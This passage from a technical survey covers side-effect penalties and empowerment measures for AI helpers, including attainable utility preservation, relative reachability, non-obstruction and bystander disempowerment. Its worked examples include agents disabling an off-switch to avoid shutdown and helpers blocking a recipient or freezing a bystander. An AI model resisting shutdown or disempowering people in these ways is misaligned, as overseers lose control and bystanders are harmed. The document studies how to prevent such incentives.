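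In their example, five agents may each want to collect a package from a mail room, and the helper decides where to leave the only key. Two agents can enter the nearest room, four can enter the next, and all five can enter a more distant common area. The helper left the key in the nearest room when $\alpha_2 = 1$, in the room that four agents could enter when $\alpha_2 = 5$, and in the common area when $\alpha_2 = 25$. Going from two agents to four raises the probability from 40% to 80%, which is worth 2 points when $\alpha_2 = 5$, so the helper will take at most two extra steps for it.

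This version doesn't require anyone to say how much each skill is worth, but it ignores how well a skill would turn out. For example, a person can start baking in a kitchen with very little flour, so baking counts as available even if it would turn out badly. Alamdari and colleagues also give a formula that multiplies the availability of each skill by its expected return, which needs the value functions again.

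*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to symbolic planning, where the agent uses a logical description of the world to search for a sequence of actions instead of learning by trial and error. It defines harmful side effects by how they change other agents' agency.

In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) present the same reward formulas as a way for AI agents to take account of people with different values. In their main example, a robot chef in a student kitchen should clean up, leave some milk and avoid contaminating food for people with allergies. They suggest giving higher caring coefficients to people with lower expected returns, or combining value functions within a group by voting. The paper has no new experiments.

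### Where the goals come from

The choice of goal distribution can change what the helper does. In the earlier example with three goals, blocking the one five steps away reduced the average by 0.20 when all three were equally likely. If that goal has a probability of 5%, blocking it reduces the average by 0.03. A helper that could gain 0.1 on its own task by blocking the path would leave it open in the first case and block it in the second. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong distribution may lead the helper to do harm.

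A uniform distribution over states can weight some features more heavily than others, depending on how the designer describes the world. Suppose a vase can be intact or broken and a box can be in any of 20 places. Ignoring travel time, breaking the vase puts half of all goal states out of reach, while jamming the box in one place puts 95% out of reach. The helper would treat the jammed box as almost twice as bad, even if nobody cares where the box is.

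Turner and colleagues hoped that agents trained on random goals would do reasonably well whatever the true goal was, and tested this on a small scale. Their agent did its task while incurring a penalty for changing its ability to earn 20 randomly generated rewards. After 10 steps, it learned the true reward, which it hadn't seen in training. In the grid with the box, it did better than an ordinary agent for 780 of 1,000 random true rewards. In a second grid, with a person pacing in the way, it did better for only 493. In both grids, it did far better when the true reward penalised the side effect, and only slightly worse when the true reward was the exact opposite. Random goals gave useful protection against the harms these grids were built to test, but the benefit for a typical unknown goal was inconsistent, and Turner and colleagues were unsure why.

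A helper could instead learn the distribution. Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning it through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and *Epistemic Side Effects* suggests inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. *Epistemic Side Effects* also notes that a helper using the averaging version needs only the expected value of each state, which would be easier to learn than the whole distribution. The worst-case rule still requires every possible value function. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests taking general human goals from large language models, so that the helper wouldn't need data about each person. None of these papers tests a distribution learned from real people.

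*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) avoided the need for a distribution by having the agent imagine swapping positions with the other agent and apply the values it had learned for itself. A selfishness weight sets the balance between this estimate and the value of the agent's own situation. In a grid shared by a robot and a cat, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive. The method works when both agents dislike the same things. But a robot without an allergy would see no reason to disinfect a kitchen, so it would make the same mistake as the helper in the peanut scenario.

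### Returns on different scales

Alamdari and colleagues note that different agents may receive rewards on very different scales, and the caring coefficients can only partly correct for this. If one agent's rewards run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 1,000, the helper will mostly serve the second. The agents' behaviour may not reveal the difference, because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 1,000 leaves its best policy unchanged.

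One way to stop people with enormous rewards from dominating the total is to score only whether each person attains a goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) still used rewards that depended on people's goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead defines a goal as a set of states and its value as the discounted probability of reaching one of them, so every goal has a value between 0 and 1. However, the score no longer reflects how much a goal matters, so getting a snack counts as much as getting urgent medicine if both are equally likely to succeed.

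### Never finishing

In Alamdari and colleagues' basic version, the helper receives the added reward only when it finishes. If the others' expected returns are negative, the helper can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes if each step has a negative reward, there is no discounting and some policy is certain to finish, because the total reward for never finishing would then be infinitely negative.

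The condition about discounting is important because a helper that discounts future rewards can prefer to wait for ever. Suppose the helper loses 1 point per step, the next agent will get −33, $\alpha_2$ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A helper that finishes in one step gets −1 − 0.9 × 33, or about −30.7, while one that waits for ever gets only −10. Scoring the next agent by its chances of success would remove this particular problem, because the added reward would never be negative.

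### Is this still help without rewards?

A helper that averages over possible goals never receives the recipient's reward and doesn't need to know the recipient's goal. But each value function depends on a reward function that a person must write or an algorithm must infer. If the distribution over goals puts all its weight on the right one, as in Craft World, the method amounts to training on the recipient's own reward. A helper that also updates the distribution as it watches the recipient is doing goal inference.

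At the other extreme, a uniform distribution over states brings the score close to discrete choice. In a deterministic world where agents can stay put, counting the states reachable in $n$ steps is the same as giving each state a value of 1 if it is within $n$ steps and 0 otherwise, and summing. Using a count therefore also means assuming that every state is an equally good goal. Averaging over goals makes this assumption explicit and lets the designer change it.

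Individual power adds up a person's chances of achieving each goal in a family of goals. The sum gives every goal the same weight, and with an exponent of 1 it ranks states exactly as an average under a uniform prior would. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that the measure "carries no prior" because the robot has no belief about which goal the person holds. That is true of the robot's beliefs, but the designer still sets the weights by choosing the family. If the family lists tea and coffee separately but has a single entry for all food, a robot will give up access to food to protect access to both drinks.

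## How can a helper protect others' options without interfering?

A score that rises with someone's options rewards a helper for adding options and for preventing their loss. But people often give up options deliberately, by eating food, spending money or walking to the end of a corridor, and the score rewards the helper for stopping them. A designer can avoid much of this problem by requiring only that the helper not reduce anyone's options below what they would otherwise have been, though the helper may then have no reason to add any.

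### The interference incentive

Krakovna and colleagues propose a future-task reward, which an agent gets for staying able to reach many possible goals, and they explain how it can lead the agent to interfere with people. Suppose a person is eating some food. Once the food is gone, the agent can't complete any later task that involves it, so the agent can get more reward by taking the food away.

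They define interference as a departure from the baseline, the default course of events, for some purpose other than the task. A designer can test an added reward for this by setting the task reward to zero and asking whether the agent would still have a reason to act. Let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and let

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_t)\right]$$

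be the added reward that a policy $\pi$ collects from the starting state. There is an interference incentive if any policy has a higher $W$ than the baseline policy.

A case with only two states shows how easily this happens. In one state the food is there, and in the other the person has eaten it. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the food at the next step, and nobody can bring it back. A later task might need the food to be there, with probability $F_0$, or to be gone, with probability $F_1$. While the food is there, these goals are worth 1 and $\gamma$. Afterwards only the second is attainable, and it is worth 1. Holding on to the food therefore pays if $F_0 + \gamma F_1 > F_1$, or

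$$F_0 > (1-\gamma)F_1$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent leaves the person alone only if there is at most a 1 in 11 chance that a later task needs the food.

The helper that blocked the corridor in Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid interfered in the same sense, because the recipient would have got its apple if the helper had done nothing.

### Crediting only what was possible anyway

Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by giving credit only for goals that would have been achievable by default. After $T$ steps, the agent works out which state $s'$ the baseline policy would have led to by then. It draws a possible goal and imagines two runs towards it, one from its actual state $s$ and one by a reference agent from $s'$. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes only when both are there. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps to goal $i$, the goal's value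 is

$$V_i(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

In a deterministic world this is the smaller of the two separate values, $\min(V_i(s), V_i(s'))$. By default the person eats the food, so the reference agent never reaches a goal that requires the food. Such goals are worth nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by taking the food.

In the earlier example with goals 1, 2 and 5 steps away, blocking the way to the farthest goal still lowers the average from 0.77 to 0.57, but opening a shortcut to it no longer raises the average above 0.77.

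This provably works in deterministic worlds. The larger of the two step counts is at least the reference agent's count, so no goal is worth more than it is under the baseline policy. Therefore, no policy can collect more of the added reward than the baseline does.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in a grid that represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal square, and the fastest route leaves the dish on the belt. The agent rewarded for future tasks took a longer route to move the dish off the belt when it had no baseline, but went straight to the goal when it had one. When a neural network estimated the values, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

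In the grids with vases and boxes, the agents caused exactly as many side effects with the baseline as without it. This is limited reassurance, because nothing in those grids changes unless the agent acts, so the baseline had nothing to filter out.

The same filter would have stopped the helper from blocking the corridor. In the small layout with a 3 × 3 room, a one-step horizon and a discount factor of 0.7, blocking scored 13.3 without the filter and standing in the corner scored 10.9. The filter counts only cells that the recipient could also have reached at that moment if the helper had stayed in its corner. A blocked recipient is still in the room, so the cells around it stop counting once it would otherwise have been deep in the corridor. This lowers the score for blocking to 4.7, while the score for standing in the corner stays at 10.9.

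But the filter also removes the helper's reason to open the door, because the door stays shut if the helper does nothing, so the cells beyond it never count. This matters little for Krakovna and colleagues' agent, which has a task of its own and needs the added reward only to prevent damage. A helper whose whole purpose is to widen someone's options would have almost no reason to act.

### When the default is a matter of chance

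The proof doesn't cover worlds with random events. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere when that happens, and it shouldn't break the vase itself the other 90% of the time.

Suppose the agent imagines the default by drawing a separate random outcome, and a later task needs the vase. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both the real room and the imagined one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Guarding the vase raises this probability to 0.9, which gives the agent a reason to get in the person's way. The incentive disappears if both rooms use the same random outcome, because the vase then survives in both with probability 0.9 whether or not the agent guards it. A simulation can do this by reusing its random seed. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulation,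 where an agent would have to predict what a particular person was about to do.

### Penalties for changing what an agent can do

Similar penalties came first. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the task reward an amount proportional to

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\right)$$

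where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $R(s;x)$ is the value in state $s$ of having $x$ as the goal, computed as in the future-task reward. This is relative reachability: the average amount by which states have become harder to reach than they are from the baseline state $s'$. In a deterministic world it gives the same incentives as the minimum rule, since the shortfall for each goal is its default value minus the smaller of the two values, and the agent can't affect the default.

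Penalising the agent when it can't get back to the baseline state would take less computation, but the penalty would be the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. With a penalty on lost empowerment, the agent could destroy a vase without being penalised, because its empowerment can stay the same if it makes one state unreachable and another newly reachable. Relative reachability avoids this by comparing states one at a time.

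Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of reward functions, which can be random. Their method, attainable utility preservation, subtracts

$$\lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

from the reward for action $a$. Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return that the agent could get for reward function $i$ after taking $a$, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The experiments used 30 random functions by default, though five were enough to prevent side effects.

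The vertical bars mean that the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains matters when designers are about to switch the agent off. Once off, the agent can earn nothing for any reward function, so disabling the switch greatly increases its abilities, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The table shows which agents behaved as intended in three small grids: one with an off-switch, one where the agent gets a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, and one where a pallet is on its way to a person.

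| Agent | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Lets the pallet through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, penalising only losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same, compared with the starting state | No | Yes | No |
| Same, compared with never having acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | No | No | Yes |

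All the agents with a penalty also avoided pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would pass every test if it used the same baseline and counted gains. If so, the table is evidence about those two choices, not evidence that using reward functions is better than using states.

Penalising gains is a poor fit for a helper, because applying the penalty to the recipient's abilities would penalise opening a door as much as closing one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* also points out that penalising gains can discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

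### From the start or from the last step

The vase on the conveyor belt shows why the starting point of the comparison matters. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off the end and broken. An agent that compares the world with one where it never acted is penalized for as long as the vase is safe, so it takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back. An agent that compares each action with doing nothing at that step is penalized for the rescue only once, so it has no reason to put the vase back.

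A step-by-step comparison with inaction needs to cover more than one step. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps, and it values staying on at 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.9. Disabling the switch now is worth 10 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 9, so the difference is only 1 when the comparison looks one step ahead. Turner and colleagues' planning agents instead simulate several steps of inaction, so their comparison includes the shutdown.

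Even with foresight, an agent that compares each action only with doing nothing at that step can avoid responsibility for what it has already set in motion. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must leave a house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing means that the vase breaks, so the broken vase is now the default and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. An agent that compares the world with one where it stayed at home has a reason to close the door.

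Krakovna and colleagues recommend making the comparison from the start and relying on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing its own work. For the vase on the belt, the designer could reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. That seems reasonable, although the designer has to notice which effects are part of the task.

The choice of baseline also determines whether a helper may withdraw help. Suppose the helper is standing on a switch that holds the recipient's door open. Stepping off halves the number of cells the recipient can reach compared with doing nothing from now on, but makes no difference compared with never having acted, because the door would have been shut all along. The step-by-step comparison, which uses the first baseline, would better protect a recipient that has come to rely on the door.

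Neither kind of comparison works if doing nothing would be disastrous. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. An agent driving the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, because its actions are compared with a crash. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define for every task.

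### Counting other people's losses

Like the future-task reward, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what the acting agent could do. Alamdari and colleagues apply the minimum rule to other agents' prospects instead. With the same value functions $V$ and probabilities $P(V)$ as in their basic reward, the helper's added reward for finishing in state $s'$ is proportional to

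$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\left(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\right)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The helper pays for leaving someone worse off than at the start and gets no credit for leaving them better off.

Under the minimum rule, one person's gain can't offset another's loss. Suppose two equally likely users of a room would each get a return of −10 if the helper left everything in place. Moving a table would change these returns to −6 and −12. The average rises from −10 to −9, so a helper that maximises the average moves the table. The minimum rule counts the first person's return as −10 instead of −6, so the average falls to −11 and the helper leaves the table where it is. Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in their doll example, where the helper left the doll in place because moving it would have made one of the six agents worse off.

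The rule still lets the helper harm someone and make up for it in another way. If the helper breaks a person's mug and does them an equally valuable favour, their expected return is unchanged and the helper receives no penalty.

The starting state is also a risky baseline in a world that changes without the helper. In the 2018 version of the sushi restaurant, the agent took the dish off the belt when relative reachability was measured from the starting state, but not when it was measured from a baseline of inaction. Alamdari and colleagues' helper could also take the sushi off the belt if someone who comes later would want it. This problem doesn't show up in their basic setting because the others act only after the helper has finished.

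### No worse off for any goal

A stricter condition, non-obstruction, asks that switching on an AI system leave a person no worse off for any goal in a chosen set $G$:

$$V_g(\text{on}) \ge V_g(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every } g \in G$$

Here $V_g(\text{on})$ is what the person, with their actual skills, would achieve if they pursued goal $g$ with the system on. The condition measures the person's abilities, not the system's. It also forbids making one goal harder to achieve in exchange for making another easier. Suppose a job seeker has a 60% chance of finding work in each of two cities. A system that changes these chances to 95% and 50% raises the average to 72.5%, but it obstructs anyone who wants to live in the second city.

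Non-obstruction is appealing partly because it explains why people would want an AI system that lets them correct it. If they have misjudged their goals or the system's design, they can still change course. But a system that accepts every correction might still obstruct people by acting too fast for anyone to correct it in time. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction alongside their own condition, shutdown instructability. They prove that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

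The main objection to non-obstruction is that it is too strict. Suppose a person doesn't yet know which of two goals they have, and their current plan would fully achieve the first and get 40% of the way to the second. An adviser knows a plan that would achieve 99% of the first and 90% of the second. Most people would want to hear about it, but non-obstruction forbids the advice if it would leave someone with the first goal 1% short. Requiring the adviser to preserve only, say, 98% of what the person would achieve without it fixes this case, but not one where the person's current plan is a serious mistake that happens to suit one narrow goal extremely well.

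The non-obstruction condition also depends on how accurately it models the way people pursue their goals. If a designer assumed that people always choose well, a system could satisfy the condition while leaving them where any mistake would be disastrous. Predicting what a real person would do for each of many goals, with and without the system, is much harder than a small grid calculation, so for now non-obstruction is more useful for thinking about help than for training a helper.

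### Bystanders

Protecting the recipient's options does not protect those of other people in the same space. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner) starts from caregiving, where the aim may be to improve someone's general autonomy rather than help with one task. A robot that does this for one person in a hospital can easily get in another's way.

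In their later paper, Yang and colleagues compare the bystander's effective empowerment under the helper's learned policy with its effective empowerment under a reference policy. If $E_B(s;\pi)$ is the bystander's effective empowerment in state $s$ when the helper follows $\pi$, its total over an episode is

$$J_B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t E_B(s_t;\pi)\right]$$

The helper disempowers the bystander if $J_B(\pi) < J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

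They prefer this to a reachability score because someone can lose influence without losing access. For example, a person in a wheelchair might be able to go to any of four rooms, each one step away, until an assistant takes over and wheels them through all four in a fixed order. The person still gets to every room, so a score that measures only whether states are reachable doesn't change. But their own actions now make no difference. If they used to choose at random, their effective empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0. Relative reachability with discounting would capture part of the loss, because some rooms now take longer to reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average value of a room drops from 0.9 to 0.77.

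Yang and colleagues also prove a condition for harm. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference policy, it raises the recipient's long-run effective empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ measure how much more often the helper chooses such actions than the reference policy would, with later steps discounted. If the bystander gains at most $\epsilon$ from everything else the helper does differently, the helper disempowers the bystander whenever

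$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$$

If the helper makes the equivalent of five extra trade-offs that each take 0.4 bits from the bystander, the bystander loses at least 2 bits, which gains of 1.5 bits elsewhere can't offset. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the losses exceed the gains, but it does focus attention on the helper's choices rather than on whether the layout contains a doorway that someone could block.

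### Four hundred small grids

Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a 5 × 5 grid, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The recipient and the bystander follow planned routes to their own goals, while the helper moves boxes. A new goal appears whenever one of the two arrives. In each layout, the researchers trained one helper to maximise the recipient's effective empowerment and another to infer and serve the recipient's goal. The baseline was a helper that acted at random. The table shows how often each trained helper disempowered the bystander.

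| What the helper can do | Maximises recipient's effective empowerment | Infers recipient's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Both use the same layouts, so the difference there comes from the helper's objective.

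The middling percentages are hard to interpret because the definition counts any shortfall, however small. A helper as likely to help the bystander as to harm it would score about 50%. If the experiments applied the definition directly, only the 96% is clear evidence that the helper systematically harms the bystander, and the 27% and 31% mean that bystanders usually did at least as well as with a random helper. The individual cases are more convincing. On one layout, a helper that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It did this when maximising empowerment but not when inferring the recipient's goal.

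The choice of reference policy also determines whether failing to rescue someone counts as disempowerment, though whether it is a harm is open to debate. On another layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the helper never moves the box because the recipient never needs to go there. This counts as disempowerment because the reference helper moves boxes at random and would sometimes free the bystander. It wouldn't count if the reference helper did nothing.

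### Why one helper froze the bystander

The helper that inferred the recipient's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the recipient. Yang and colleagues suggest that this helper treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the way of the recipient's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise.

The helper that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this. Its score comes from simulations in which the bystander moves at random. The researchers suggest that the score therefore already allowed for the bystander's movements, so the helper had little need to suppress them. If that is right, the 27% depends on a simplification in how they estimated empowerment. A helper with a more accurate model of where the bystander was going might score higher by freezing it.

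The same simplification weakens the link between the experiments and the wheelchair argument. To estimate someone's influence, the program simulates each of their possible next actions, then has everyone, including the helper, move at random until three steps have passed. This method detects boxes in the way, but it would largely miss a helper that kept countering the bystander's actions, because the simulated helper moves at random instead of following the learned policy.

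### Including the bystander in the reward

To protect the bystander, Yang and colleagues had the helper maximise the sum of the recipient's and the bystander's effective empowerment. They tested this on 110 layouts where each agent needs a key before it can enter its goal. In 106 of them, a helper serving only the recipient disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's effective empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the recipient significantly less.

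Some of that cost may be avoidable. The sum rewards the helper for raising the bystander's options as well as for not lowering them, so it can take help from the recipient to give the bystander more than it would have had anyway. A designer could instead use the full score for the recipient, $J_R$, and subtract only the bystander's shortfall from a baseline:

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\left(0,\; J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)\right)$$

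This rule would still reward the helper for expanding the recipient's options, while discouraging it from reducing anyone else's. Yang and colleagues didn't test it. Their other two difficulties would remain, because someone would have to decide how much weight the bystander gets, and the helper would have to know which actions each bystander can take. Counting reachable states doesn't require knowing anyone's actions, but it wouldn't account for the person in the wheelchair.

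## When do the cheap measures disagree with empowerment?

Entropic choice can be higher than empowerment because it includes the effects of chance, and lower because it depends on what the recipient tends to do. Both differences follow from the formula for effective empowerment, the information that the recipient's actions carry about its state $n$ steps ahead under its own policy $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\pi}_n = H_\pi(S_{t+n}) - H_\pi(S_{t+n} \mid A^n)$$

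The first term is entropic choice, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Empowerment, $\mathcal{E}_n$, is the highest value this difference can take under any way of choosing actions. Belikov therefore calls it a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not of the policy. Combining the two definitions gives

$$\mathrm{EC}_n - \mathcal{E}_n = H_\pi(S_{t+n} \mid A^n) - \left(\mathcal{E}_n - \mathcal{E}^{\pi}_n\right)$$

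Noise raises entropic choice relative to empowerment, and control that the recipient has but doesn't use lowers it. These effects can cancel out. Suppose a commuter could drive to either of two towns but always takes a bus that goes to one of them at random. Entropic choice and empowerment are both 1 bit, but all the entropy comes from the bus's random destination.

### Deterministic worlds

In a deterministic environment, entropic choice equals effective empowerment, which uses the recipient's own policy, because no uncertainty about the resulting state remains once the actions are known. Franzmeyer and colleagues state this result for empowerment itself, but their derivation first replaces the best way of choosing actions with the recipient's policy. Empowerment as originally defined is, in this setting, the logarithm of the number of reachable states, and entropic choice matches it only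 if the recipient is equally likely to end up in each of them.

Even a recipient that moves at random rarely reaches every cell equally often. In an open field, a recipient with five actions can reach 13 cells in two steps, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits. If it picks every action equally often, its entropic choice is 3.54 bits, because more action sequences lead to some cells than to others. The gap grows with the horizon. In 100 steps, the recipient can reach 20,201 cells, so its empowerment is 14.3 bits, but its entropic choice when moving at random is only about 9.4 bits, equivalent to about 680 equally likely cells.

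The helper also has to be predictable. If it moves at random and can get in the recipient's way, the recipient's actions alone don't determine the outcome, even if the physics of the grid is deterministic.

### Five one-step cases

In each case below, the recipient has four actions and acts once. It could end up in any of eight states, each equally likely to be its goal. Attainable value is its best chance of reaching a goal, averaged over all eight.

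| Case | Discrete choice | Entropic choice | Immediate choice | Empowerment | Attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: four actions lead to four different states, and the recipient picks each equally often | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.5 |
| Pure chance: every action leads to one of the eight states at random | 8 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0.125 |
| Settled habit: as in free choice, but the recipient picks one action 97% of the time | 4 | 0.24 bits | 0.24 bits | 2 bits | 0.5 |
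| Duplicate actions: all four lead to the same state | 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0.125 |
| Helper's lift: the helper sends the recipient to one of four floors at random, whatever button the recipient presses | 4 or 1 | 2 or 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0.125 |

In the last row, the second figure for discrete and entropic choice is the score once the helper's action is known. The recipient picks each action equally often in every case except settled habit. Effective empowerment differs from empowerment only in that case, where it is 0.24 bits.

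Attainable value is the only stand-in that ranks all five cases as empowerment does. When empowerment is zero, the recipient's actions make no difference, so its chances of reaching the eight states add up to 1 and average 1/8.

### Chance counted as choice

Discrete and entropic choice are higher when the recipient moves purely by chance than when it chooses freely, even though moving by chance leaves it with no control. A helper trained to increase either score would therefore have a reason to make the recipient's movements more random, for example by making the floor slippery.

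Rare accidents inflate discrete choice much more than entropic choice. Suppose the recipient can freely choose among four states, but 1% of the time it slips and lands at random in one of eight states, including those four. The slips double discrete choice from 4 to 8. Entropic choice rises only from 2 to 2.05 bits, while empowerment falls from 2 to 1.95 bits. Discrete choice is therefore the riskier score when there is a little noise, while entropic choice goes badly wrong only when there is a lot.

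A helper that sees the recipient's actions could correct for this by measuring the entropy of the outcomes after each action and subtracting it. This doesn't work if the helper sees only states, because it can't tell whether the recipient chose to go left or slid there.

This failure follows from the definitions, but no published experiment seems to show a helper exploiting it. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that the assumptions behind immediate choice may occasionally fail in foraging and tag, but they found that this did no harm. The closest example is probably the agent that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained, which kept a fence open because a pet's random movements added to the agent's own reward.

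### Recipients that know what they want

A settled habit leaves all four options in place, so discrete choice and empowerment don't change. Entropic and immediate choice fall by almost 90%.

Immediate choice, the entropy of the recipient's next action, falls as the recipient cares more about which action it takes, even if its options stay the same. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational recipient, which picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. To pick one action 97% of the time, the recipient must value it about 4.6 points above each of the others. Doubling all its rewards would widen the gap to 9.1 points and reduce immediate choice from 0.24 to about 0.005 bits.

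In principle, a helper that maximizes entropic choice could keep a door closed. Suppose the recipient paces at random around the four cells of its room while the door is closed, but walks straight to an apple and stays there when the door is open. If the horizon is long enough for the recipient to reach the apple, its entropic choice is 2 bits with the door closed and 0 with it open. If there are four cells beyond the door, opening it raises the recipient's empowerment from 2 to 3 bits.

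Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers opened the door when trained on entropic choice with suitable settings, so the recipient's future presumably stayed varied enough once it could get through. In their two grids, discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour under every setting, even when helper and recipient learned at the same time. In tag, a low score was also a sign of trouble, as the recipient's immediate choice averaged 56.7% of the maximum in play where it did well and 26.9% where it did badly. So the evidence that decisiveness misleads a helper comes from how the measure is defined, and in the games tested so far, a recipient with an obvious best move often happens to be in difficulty.

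If a person acts without any randomness, they have effective empowerment only to an observer who doesn't know their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured effective empowerment for such an observer in 1,000 randomly generated sets of 50 states, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes, any of which could be the goal. It came to 0.50 bits per state, compared with 0.59 bits for empowerment, but the same state scored highest on both measures in only 57.8% of the sets.

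The distinction also matters for the programming assistant that stops where text becomes hard to predict. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a programmer writing boilerplate as having low empowerment because their actions are predictable. That is true of effective empowerment, but by the original definition the programmer has plenty of empowerment even at a predictable line, since they could type anything.

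### Actions that make no difference

Only immediate choice counts duplicate actions as extra choice, and this could have serious consequences. A Boltzmann-rational recipient picks all its actions equally often when none is better than another. If a helper locked it in a cell where its actions made no difference, its immediate choice would be at its maximum, but its empowerment would be zero.

In the small grids, Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by computing immediate choice from the recipient's movements between states, which makes it one-step entropic choice and gives a locked cell a score of 0. In foraging, they instead converted the recipient's learned action values into probabilities and took the entropy of those probabilities, which is high wherever the values are close together.

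Freezing the recipient's policy probably helped here, because the recipient kept waiting beside apples even when its new partner was useless, so its immediate choice was low. A recipient that kept learning would eventually find that no action led to a reward without help. Its action values would then converge, and a helper that never helped could score almost perfectly. Nobody has reported this, and nobody seems to have tested for it.

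### Outcomes that depend on the helper

When the helper operates the lift, the recipient visits four floors without choosing any of them, like the person in a wheelchair in Yang and colleagues' example. Conditioning on the helper's actions correctly gives 0 bits.

But conditioning can also overstate the recipient's control. Suppose the recipient and the helper each press a button numbered 0 to 3 at the same moment, and the lift goes to the floor given by the sum of the two numbers, counting from 0 again after 3. If the helper presses at random, all four floors are equally likely whatever the recipient presses, so the recipient's empowerment is 0. Given the helper's number, though, the floor depends only on the recipient's button, so the conditioned entropic choice is 2 bits. The formula measures the control the recipient would have if it knew in advance what the helper would do. That is reasonable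 when the helper is predictable, but it greatly overstates the recipient's control when the helper is erratic.

Assuming that the helper stands still removes the randomness but creates another way for the measures to disagree with empowerment. A helper strong enough to carry the recipient could keep returning it to the middle of the room, where the recipient would have the most options if the helper stopped.

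These examples come from the definitions, and the experimental evidence is thin. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that Du and colleagues' assistant had mixed results in their two grids because its score includes some of the assistant's own control along with the recipient's. They didn't test this.

### Two certain outcomes or three uncertain ones

Attainable value agrees with empowerment in the five cases above, but Ji and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. In one state, the agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty. In another, there are three outcomes, and the agent reaches the one it aims for with probability 23/30 and otherwise lands in one of the other two. The table scores both states using the same eight equally likely goals as before and assumes that the agent aims for each outcome equally often.

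| Measure | Two certain outcomes | Three uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 2 | 3 |
| Entropic choice | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.57 bits |
| Attainable value | 0.25 | 0.29 |

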